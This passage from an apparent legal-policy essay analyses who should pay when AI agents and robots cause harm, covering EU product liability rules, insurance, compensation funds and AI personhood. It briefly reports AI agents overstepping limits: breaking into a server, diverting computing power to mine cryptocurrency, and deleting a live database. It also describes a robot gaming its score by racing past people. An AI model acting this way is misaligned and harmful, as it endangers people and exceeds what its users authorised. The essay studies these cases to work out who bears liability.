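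Persistence and opacity are less useful than some of the other factors. Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which AI agents faced one obstacle after another, and none of the agents drifted from its objective. If nearly all agents are persistent, persistence won't help a court tell one case from another. Opacity is an odd sign of intention, because failing to understand why something happened is no evidence that it happened on purpose. It is a better reason to make the company that controls the system explain what happened, or lose the case if it can't, as Gervais and Nay also suggest.

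### Why agency law doesn't fit

Under the ordinary law of agency, principals answer for their agents. But the American Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal. This excludes programs, which aren't persons and can't agree to anything. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that the law instead treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

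In contract law, this can leave the user worse off than someone who employs a human. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and says nothing about cost. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, though others charge $75 and $100. The assistant probably had authority to spend that much, because the test is whether an agent could reasonably believe the principal consented.

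A human assistant whom Heyneman had asked to get him into Davos would probably fail that test by agreeing to a $31,000 sponsorship. Under American rules, the organisers could then hold Heyneman to the deal only if something he had done led them reasonably to believe that the assistant had authority. When the assistant is a program, there is no agent whose beliefs a court could examine. If the program is a tool, like a typewriter, its offer looks like Heyneman's own. Desai and Riedl would rather solve such problems through software design than by applying rules made for humans. For example, the interfaces that connect an agent to other companies' services could limit what it can do.

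For claims about injury or damage, the instrument view can help the user instead. Vicarious liability depends on another person's wrong, and an instrument can't commit one, so the victim has to prove that its owner or someone else was at fault. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents and designing them to refuse illegal orders. An agent's breach of such a duty could then count as the wrong that vicarious liability requires, but imposing duties on AI agents would be a large change to the law.

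### Can a machine go on a frolic?

Yao compares an AI agent that replaces its goal with a new one to an employee on a frolic, such as a delivery driver who takes the van to visit a friend for the weekend and hits a cyclist. The employer may not have to pay, and Yao would excuse the AI agent's user too. DeMott rejects the comparison and argues that a program is still the user's instrument when it malfunctions, even in ways nobody anticipated.

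DeMott has the better argument on whether everyone should escape liability. The cyclist can sue the driver for what he does in his private life, but an AI agent has no private life, and if its conduct is attributed to nobody, the victim has nobody to sue. Alice's agent wouldn't qualify for the exception anyway, because it broke into the server to book her class.

The closest thing to a frolic may be a case that IMDA mentions, in which an agent began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which served no purpose its principals had given it. It would be harsh to hold an ordinary user liable for this, but the developer trained the system and is better placed to find out why it happened. Yao would also turn to the developer, so a frolic would change only who is responsible. In California, a user could reach much the same result without the excuse by showing that they were careful and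 that the developer was at fault.

### The careful deployer's objection

Some of the lawyers IMDA consulted worried that holding deployers responsible for everything their agents do would create a moral hazard. Such a rule may also seem unfair to a company that has taken every reasonable precaution.

Others in the group replied that even careful companies choose to use agents knowing that the agents are unpredictable. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* similarly argues that agency law lets principals act through others but doesn't let them escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. The law already holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work, even when the employers were careful.

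Making deployers pay only when they are at fault can go wrong. Suppose a firm's clerks cost $500,000 a year and carelessly cause $50,000 of harm, which the firm has to pay for. An AI agent would do the same work for $480,000 but cause $100,000 of harm, however carefully the firm tested it.

| | Clerks | Agent, if the firm pays only for its own fault | Agent, if the firm always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
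| Cost to the firm | $550,000 | $480,000 | $580,000 |
| Loss left with victims | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $550,000 | $580,000 | $580,000 |

If the firm pays only when it is at fault, it saves $70,000 by switching to the agent, although the switch leaves society $30,000 worse off overall. If it pays regardless of fault, it keeps the clerks until a safer or cheaper agent is available. This supports Ayres and Balkin's view that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI.

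The reply is much weaker for someone like Alice, who makes no profit from her agent and can't spread a large loss over thousands of customers. IMDA's group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to businesses that supply consumers, and capping the amount. Strict liability would also be fairer to a careful business if it could recover the money from a developer whose mistake caused the harm, but under terms like Anysphere's it might get back only a few months' fees.

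## The EU Product Liability Directive: paying without proof of fault

Contract terms like Anysphere's can leave a victim with little or no compensation, and so can a company's proof that it took reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) removes both obstacles for people harmed by a defective product. The manufacturer must pay even if it was not careless, and neither a contract nor national law may limit what it owes.

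The new rules cover products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the new rules nor the 1985 directive they replace. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

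### Software as a product

The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. A court may have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is information or the output of a defective product, but an agent that deletes files is clearly doing more than providing information. The rules also exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

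If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from the maker of the component or the maker of the product. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a company that stores and ships the goods may be liable instead. These rules work well for a robot shipped into the EU, but an agent that customers use over the internet may have no importer or warehouse, so its victims could still have to pursue a company abroad.

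The Directive does not include ordinary deployers among the possible defendants. In our fictional warehouse, Ana could use it to sue the developer of the robots, but not the company that bought them and sent them down shared aisles. That company would count as a manufacturer only if it had built the robots for its own use or substantially modified them before putting them to work. Amazon could count as the manufacturer of its own robots, though national law on workplace injuries may affect whether its staff can sue it.

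### When the system did what it was told

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot that delivers 100 boxes an hour, as its maker promised, is still defective if it lacks that safety. Whether a system is defective when it follows a bad instruction depends largely on who gave the instruction.

The developer's instructions are part of the product's design. Ana's robot cut close to people because the developer wrote a score that didn't count falls. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, people can expect algorithms "designed in such a way as to prevent hazardous product behaviour". A robot that gains points by racing past people doesn't meet that expectation, even though no part of it is broken.

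The same reasoning covers what a product learns after sale. A court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning, and under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. On compensation, this comes close to directly rejecting Matthias's argument. The maker of his galloping toy dog could normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. But the Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and the ability to send updates counts as control.

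A user's instructions are harder to classify. Suppose the developer had written a sensible score but also let managers type in goals. A manager typed "clear the backlog by noon, whatever it takes", and the robots sped up around people as a result. The manager chose the words badly, but people often give hasty instructions, and a court has to judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use. That includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A robot that endangers people because of an ordinary, careless instruction is probably defective. A warning in the manual wouldn't change this, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

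If the robots had instead refused to speed up, and the manager had used a stolen maintenance code to remove their speed limit, the fault would lie in the user's goal rather than the design. The robots might be no more defective than a car that someone drives into a crowd. Most real cases will fall between these two. A court could reasonably ask whether the developer should have built the system to check with someone, or to keep to a safe limit, when it received such an instruction.

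If the design and the instruction are both at fault, the developer must still pay Ana in full, because the Directive doesn't allow a reduction for what a third party did. The developer could try to recover part of the money from the warehouse company under national law. Only Ana's own fault could reduce her compensation. This matters for personal agents because the person harmed is often the one who gave the instruction.

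Only component makers have a defence based on following instructions. They aren't liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer. If a robot company had ordered a navigation model that maximises deliveries and ignores falls, the model's developer might escape liability, but the robot company would still have to pay.

### Obtaining the evidence

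Ana has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She can't see the robot's score, but once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. A one-page list of what earned and lost the robot points would help Ana considerably in proving her case.

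The Directive also lets her rely on several presumptions, all of which the developer can rebut:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose evidence, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the harm | The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm |
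| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions is unlikely to help with a misread goal. The Directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, whereas Ana's robot was driving smoothly. The presumption for excessively difficult cases is more useful, since the recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty and don't require claimants to explain how an AI system works.

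The Directive doesn't define "likely", and much depends on how courts interpret it. The standard makes claims easier to prove in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. It may not help workers like those at Amazon's robotic warehouses, because a court that takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would still reject a claim based on a 44% chance that the system caused the injury.

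### An injured worker, a company without its data and an investor

The Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Who suffers the loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A worker injured by a robot | Yes | It covers death and personal injury |
| A company whose agent deletes its business data | No | The claimant isn't a natural person, and the data are professional |
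| An investor whose agent makes a bad trade | No | The loss is purely economic |

Ana could recover her medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. National law cannot cap any of these amounts.

PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its live database, would get nothing, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The second rule means that a self-employed photographer would also get nothing if an agent deleted her client files. If it deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a backup and could recover them for free. The assistant that "cleans up" a desktop by deleting every file could therefore give rise to a claim, but only if the files were private.

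The rules treat physical property more generously than data. If a robot smashed a laptop that the photographer used for both work and family, she could recover its value, but not the cost of restoring files she used for both. According to the Directive's recitals, this exclusion is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. That reason is understandable, but it has little to do with who could have prevented the loss. The Directive doesn't cover leaks of personal data either, so the strangers whose information leaked in Singapore's class-booking example would have to rely on data protection law.

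An investor whose agent buys 500 Ford shares instead of $500 worth has no claim under the Directive, even if the developer designed the agent badly. The investor may still have a claim under contract or national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its draft statement on English law, expected contracts to be the most important framework for many commercial losses from AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*.

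There is a reasonable case for leaving out financial losses, because businesses can negotiate terms and buy insurance, and a single faulty trading agent could cause losses to thousands of strangers as prices move. But the argument is weak for an ordinary customer who can't negotiate a broker's terms. Most of the software agents in the cases so far caused financial losses or damaged business data, so the Directive's broad definition of a product will help fewer of their victims than it seems to.

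### Risks that nobody could have discovered

An injured person may still lose because of the "development risk defence". A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew.

This standard is much harder to meet than reasonable care. Suppose again that nobody expected Ana's robot to make people fall, and that the developer ran a 6,000-hour trial without seeing a fall. That trial might well defeat a negligence claim. But at one fall per 2,000 hours, a 20,000-hour trial would almost certainly have recorded one. The methods for running such a trial already existed, so the defect was probably discoverable. The developer would then have to pay, even if a trial that long would have been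 unreasonably expensive.

The defence becomes more plausible if the robot learns its shortcut after sale, in conditions that no test had reproduced. The outcome then depends on how we describe the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn to race past people at this junction. But the defence should fail if the defect is that the robot can learn dangerous ways of scoring points, because researchers have known about that problem for years. Philosophers similarly disagree about how specifically someone must be able to foresee a harm to be blamed for it.

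The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the general description. But a recital only helps to interpret a directive, and the article containing the defence makes no exception for machines that learn. If courts prefer the specific description, the defence will bring back the gap that Matthias described. The developer would be neither to blame nor liable, and Ana would bear the cost of her injury.

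Any such gap should be short for products that stay connected to their makers. The defence depends on what could be discovered while the product was within the manufacturer's control, and that control can last for years if the manufacturer keeps sending updates. Once falls have been reported, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

Member states can opt out of the defence. A state that already makes manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce such a rule later for specific categories of product, if the rule is proportionate and serves a public interest. It must first wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could use this power to remove the defence for robots that keep learning around people.

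### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Because the Directive leaves out ordinary deployers, Ana would need another basis for suing the warehouse company, and in most cases that means proving fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 alongside the new product rules, would have made fault easier to prove.

The proposal would still have required fault for liability, and its main provision concerned causation. Suppose the developer had told the company to keep the robots out of shared aisles, and the company ignored the instruction. If the robots counted as a high-risk AI system and Ana proved this breach, a court would have presumed that the breach caused the robot's behaviour, provided that was reasonably likely. The company could have rebutted the presumption, and Ana would still have had to show that the robot's behaviour caused her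 fall.

If a company refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, victims could also have asked a court to order disclosure before they sued. This would have helped victims who needed the evidence to decide which company to sue. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

Firms like PocketOS's car-rental customers have no claim under the Directive on defective products. The proposal wasn't limited to natural persons or to particular kinds of loss, so these firms might have benefited from its presumption if national law allowed their claim and the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

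The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement on it. That May, a parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission made the withdrawal official in October with its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

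Cristina Frattone argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Businesses would still have needed advice on each country's law, since the proposal changed procedure but not the definition of fault. This also limits what victims lost, because a company that used its robots carefully and followed every instruction would have escaped liability under the proposal too. In 2020, the European Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which would have covered that company, but the Commission didn't propose it.

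### National laws and the British proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. By June, only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to a survey on Mondaq. Finland's draft keeps its existing rule that manufacturers are liable even for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep the defence for such defects. Ana's chances could therefore depend on which country her warehouse is in. If that country misses the deadline, she may have trouble relying on the new rules against a private company, because a directive generally binds companies only through national law.

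The Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, although Northern Ireland has to implement it. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on similar reforms for Great Britain. The commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products however they are supplied, and covering the destruction of data. Business data would remain excluded, as would defects that nobody could have discovered. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

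The proposals are clearer than the Directive on the question of bad instructions. They list seven principles, set out in Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, and a product that fails any one of them would be less safe than people are entitled to expect. A product fails one of these principles if the maker could reasonably have removed or reduced the risk, given the cost, without compromising the product's benefits. The robot in Ana's case would probably fail it, even if it followed its score perfectly, because sensors costing $60,000 a year could prevent falls costing $400,000.

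That principle looks a lot like Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Under a stricter principle, the only test is whether the product, used in a way one could reasonably expect, caused damage beyond what such use ordinarily involves. A claimant could rely on this stricter principle without identifying any precaution the developer should have taken.

The commission also proposes a new rule for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. If a claim is worth £80,000, accepting the defect would cost the developer about £40,000, provided the claimant also proved causation. Ignoring legal costs, the developer does better to fight if it has more than an even chance of rebutting the presumption. A developer whose own records show an obvious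 defect would do better to accept and pay half. The courts could adjust the percentage, and they would need to raise it in such cases to avoid giving these developers a discount they don't deserve.

### Who should bear the cost

One argument for strict liability is that manufacturers can absorb losses better than the people they injure. They can insure themselves or raise their prices slightly, as the Law Commission explains (quoted in Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law*, 2026). If a developer sells 10,000 robots and their defects cause €5 million of injuries, it can cover the cost by adding €500 to the price of each robot. Without strict liability, a few people like Ana may lose their savings.

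Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never hear about. Suppose a €2 million redesign would prevent all €5 million of those injuries, but only the developer's engineers know it is possible. A claimant can't easily show that the developer was negligent for omitting a precaution nobody else has thought of. If the developer has to pay for the injuries whether or not it was negligent, the redesign saves it €3 million.

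But the manufacturer isn't always best placed to prevent the harm. If the warehouse company could prevent the same injuries much more cheaply than the developer could, by fencing off the aisles, making only the developer pay could leave the company with little reason to build the fence. The Directive partly deals with this by letting national law decide whether the developer can recover money from the company. The developer could also refuse to sell robots to warehouses without fences.

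The main worry is that strict liability will keep useful products off the market. Suppose human-driven delivery vans injure 50 pedestrians a year in a city, and driverless vans would injure only 20. Each injury costs €100,000, and the manufacturer of the driverless vans would make €1.5 million a year before paying any compensation. If it had to pay for every injury, it would owe €2 million a year. It would withdraw the vans, since it receives nothing for the injuries they prevent, and another 30 people would be injured each year.

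The Directive reduces this problem because it makes manufacturers pay only for defects. If defects caused five of the 20 injuries, the manufacturer would owe €500,000 and could stay in business. The other 15 victims would have no claim under the Directive. A government that wanted to compensate them without discouraging the safer vans could make the operators of human-driven vans pay for every injury too. Those operators would then owe €5 million a year, and the driverless vans would have a financial advantage that reflects their better safety record.

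Legislators have made other concessions to innovation. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree with the company not to recover compensation from it. This seems sensible, because the victim can still claim the full amount. Freshfields notes that the terms of reference for Britain's review include promoting innovation as a consideration.

The development risk defence is harder to justify, because it leaves victims to bear the losses. Making developers pay for undiscoverable defects would give them a reason to release products gradually, watch them closely and spend more on finding out what they might do, before thousands of robots are working among people. Supporters of the defence can argue that liability won't make anyone take precautions against a danger that nobody could have discovered. That is true of the particular danger, but a developer who expects surprises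 can still take these general precautions.

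## Compulsory insurance, compensation funds and legal personhood for machines

A right to compensation is worth little if whoever owes the money can't pay, and people hurt by a product that wasn't defective may have no such right. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider three ways to compensate people harmed by robots. Manufacturers or owners could be required to buy insurance, a fund could pay victims, or the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause.

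### Compulsory insurance

Arizona already requires insurance for delivery robots like the one that allegedly knocked down Trudy Perez. A business using them must have at least $100,000 of general liability cover for damages arising from their operation (Arizona State Legislature, *28-1228. Insurance*).

This doesn't guarantee that Perez will receive anything. Liability insurance covers what the business owes, and the insurance section doesn't make it liable for her injury. A neighbouring section treats the business as the robot's operator, but "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic laws, according to FindLaw. Perez still needs a legal basis for her claim, such as carelessness by Starship. To pay victims when nobody is at fault, a state would have to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability, or require insurance that covers the injury itself, as workers' compensation does.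 The minimum coverage is also low. If a small operator with no other assets owed a victim $400,000, the insurer might pay only $100,000.

Insurance can also make robots safer if premiums depend on the risk. Suppose a firm owes $200,000 a year for injuries its robots cause, and better sensors costing $80,000 a year would halve that. An insurer that adds 25% to its expected payouts would charge $250,000 a year without the sensors and $125,000 with them, so the firm would save $45,000 a year after paying for the sensors. But if the insurer can't tell which firms have the sensors, it may charge them all the same, and a firm that fitted them would spend $80,000 a year without lowering its premium.

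Some insurers check the safety of the AI agents they cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one specialist insurer that covers agents only if they meet a safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. CSIS wants governments to license independent bodies to do such checks. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper, but the paper also reports good evidence against relying on insurers. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied insurance against cyberattacks and found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance the attackers.

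### New risks and shared failures

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but they have few such records for AI. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. One problem is that customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. Another is the size of the largest possible loss.

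CSIS also points to how widely losses vary, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed Moffatt to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But a chatbot's bad advice and a developer's use of pirated books are different risks that an insurer could price separately, which weakens the comparison.

Correlated failures are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim each year, and the total is rarely far from $10 million. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing for everyone at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. It must either hold far more capital or refuse to sell the cover.

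Many American insurers have prepared to refuse cover for harm involving generative AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published forms for excluding it, and insurers could use the main ones from January 2026. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for injuries such as defamation, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings for such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and that 2,369 were in force. As of April 2026, regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of the requests.

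These figures count filings, which let an insurer use an exclusion but don't show that it has done so. AIG, for example, was among the large insurers that had filed by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), but CSIS reports that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Many older policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. The exclusions also may not affect delivery robots, whose navigation software may not be generative. In July, however, the company behind the standard forms confirmed that it was drafting new exclusions for AI agents.

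Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. Insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, they note, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Specialist insurers now sell AI cover, but only up to $25–50 million per customer, which is ample for a delivery robot but very little for a failure that affects thousands of businesses.

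### A fund on the nuclear model

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with it by combining private insurance, pooled contributions and a cap on liability. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal nuclear regulator, gives the current figures:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
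| Contributions from every reactor in the scheme, due only after an accident | Up to about $158 million each, or $15 billion in all |
| A surcharge if a court finds that this may not be enough | Up to about $7.9 million each, or $750 million in all |

The industry therefore owes at most about $16.3 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes the government as the next layer. But Congress has committed only to deciding whether more relief is needed, so victims of an enormous accident are not guaranteed full compensation.

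The scheme worked fairly well after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The total was well within the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the accident didn't test the pooled contributions.

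Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for the most advanced AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims couldn't sue anyone else. One of Trout's reasons for requiring insurance is that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, and premiums would make them pay for those risks up front. Others propose copying the pooled contributions too. CSIS cites an industry coalition's sketch with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions.

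The main objection is that caps and pools weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a developer could spend $150 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents $200 million of harm on average. But if the law caps liability at $5 billion, the precaution saves the developer only $100 million. If ten developers instead share the full cost of every accident equally, the precaution saves the developer only $20 million.

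Trout replies that bankruptcy already works as a cap. If the developer has only $3 billion, the precaution saves it at most $60 million without insurance. A $5 billion cap with compulsory insurance would be an improvement, provided the premium reflects whether the developer takes the precaution. Trout therefore wants a cap well above what developers could pay themselves. This is a good reply, but such a cap could still be too low. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if the cap is above $7.5 billion.

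The reply also doesn't deal with pooling. Trout describes how nuclear companies inspect one another's plants through an industry body, which once got a chief executive removed by passing ignored warnings to the company's board and the regulator. AI developers might also inspect one another, since a disaster at one would damage trust in all of them. But they are close rivals and may not want competitors examining their models.

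Deciding when an AI fund should pay would also be harder. The United States has about a hundred reactors, at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Under Trout's definition, lawyers could argue for years about whether the Hugging Face break-in could easily have been a catastrophe. Ana's broken wrist and PocketOS's lost weekend plainly don't qualify, so victims of everyday accidents would need a different scheme.

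The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports compulsory insurance on the nuclear model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that a cap may encourage carelessness but argues that compulsory cover for catastrophes would push insurers to invest in preventing them. According to Keith's *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (2026), experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 noted that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share weaknesses, which would make such insurance hard to price.

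### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's third idea, a legal status for robots as "electronic persons", was the most controversial. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They argued that the proposal exaggerated what robots could do, and that a company can be a legal person only because humans represent and direct it. By 2020 the Parliament was calling instead for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

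The idea has since returned in a more practical form. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish natural persons, whose rights rest on what they are, from fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates because they are useful. An agent would need only fictional personhood to pay for the harm it causes, so nobody has to settle whether it is conscious.

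In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest letting victims sue the agent itself, so that a court could seize its money or stop its software. They base this on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach.

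But Alexander and colleagues point out that this procedure doesn't make the ship a person. It gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, as in the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. A legislature could therefore let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. A copy of an agent may also be worth almost nothing, unlike a ship, which is usually valuable.

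In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It would have to disclose its owners, and a digital key would link its agents to its assets. They argue that agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so the threat of losing these would give agents a reason to behave.

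Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" in May 2026. Its deregulation ministry argues that an agent can't take real risks without its own assets and limited liability, according to La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* recounts the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Arbel and his co-authors think registration and seizable assets would answer his objection, but they criticise the bill for omitting the registries and keys that would help victims find the right company.

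The bill may end up less radical than it sounds. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each company would need a human administrator, though researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing boards of AI agents. In August the governing party's leader in the Senate said the party would amend the bill to require identifiable humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. The bill was still in the Senate that autumn.

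The economist Shruti Rajagopalan makes a more general case against personhood in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Personhood alone would give an agent a name in a lawsuit but no representative or assets. She would instead require registration, identification, proof of ability to pay and a way to suspend the agent, as the law does for aircraft and ships.

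Arizona's rules for delivery robots are a simple version of this. Besides the insurance, each robot must display a unique number and its owner's name and contact details, according to an Arizona State Senate summary. Perez knows whom to sue without the robot having to be a legal person. Gervais and Nay likewise think that attributing an agent's conduct to people and companies achieves in practice what personhood would. By contrast, Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, supports personhood as a tool for closing responsibility gaps.

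### An agent with $100,000 that causes $2 million of harm

Suppose an agent is a legal person with $100,000 of its own, and a court orders it to pay $2 million. Who bears the remaining $1.9 million depends mainly on whether the victims can also claim from the agent's owner.

| Arrangement | Agent pays | Owner pays | Insurer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim against the owner | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,900,000 |
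| The same, with insurance at Arizona's minimum | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $1,800,000 |
| A claim against an owner who has $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,400,000 |
| A claim against an owner who can pay in full | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | $0 | $0 |

The first row is close to the original Argentine bill, under which the company must pay for the damage from its own assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. Victims of an ordinary company with little money have the same problem, although they can sometimes also sue a careless employee or director.

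Limited liability can also make it profitable to run a dangerous agent. Suppose the agent earns its owner $60,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing the $2 million harm. The harm averages $100,000 a year, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would shut the agent down. An owner who can lose only the agent's $100,000 faces an average loss of $5,000 a year and will probably keep it running.

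Supporters of personhood could require each agent to have $2 million of insurance. That would solve the problem, but victims would be paid by the insurance, which the law could require the owner to buy without making the agent a person. Personhood adds most when nobody can find an owner, but an agent that nobody controls is also the least likely to have registered or bought insurance.

### What money leaves unanswered

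Victims who receive the full $2 million may still want someone to answer for what happened, so Danaher's retribution gap remains after the insurer has paid. Bankrupting the agent wouldn't close that gap, because it is hard to see how an agent could suffer from losing its money. Sparrow raised the same objection to punishing machines. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to hold their own assets but concedes that nobody can shame an agent, or meaningfully fine or imprison it.

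Schemes that pay victims without proof of fault may even make an explanation less likely. A fund that compensated Ana for her broken wrist wouldn't need to find out who wrote the robot's score or why it had no sensors. For many victims, prompt payment would be worth going without an explanation, especially after a case as slow as the Holbrooks'. But a legislature could require both payment and an explanation, by making the company investigate each serious injury and name a person to explain the findings to the victim.
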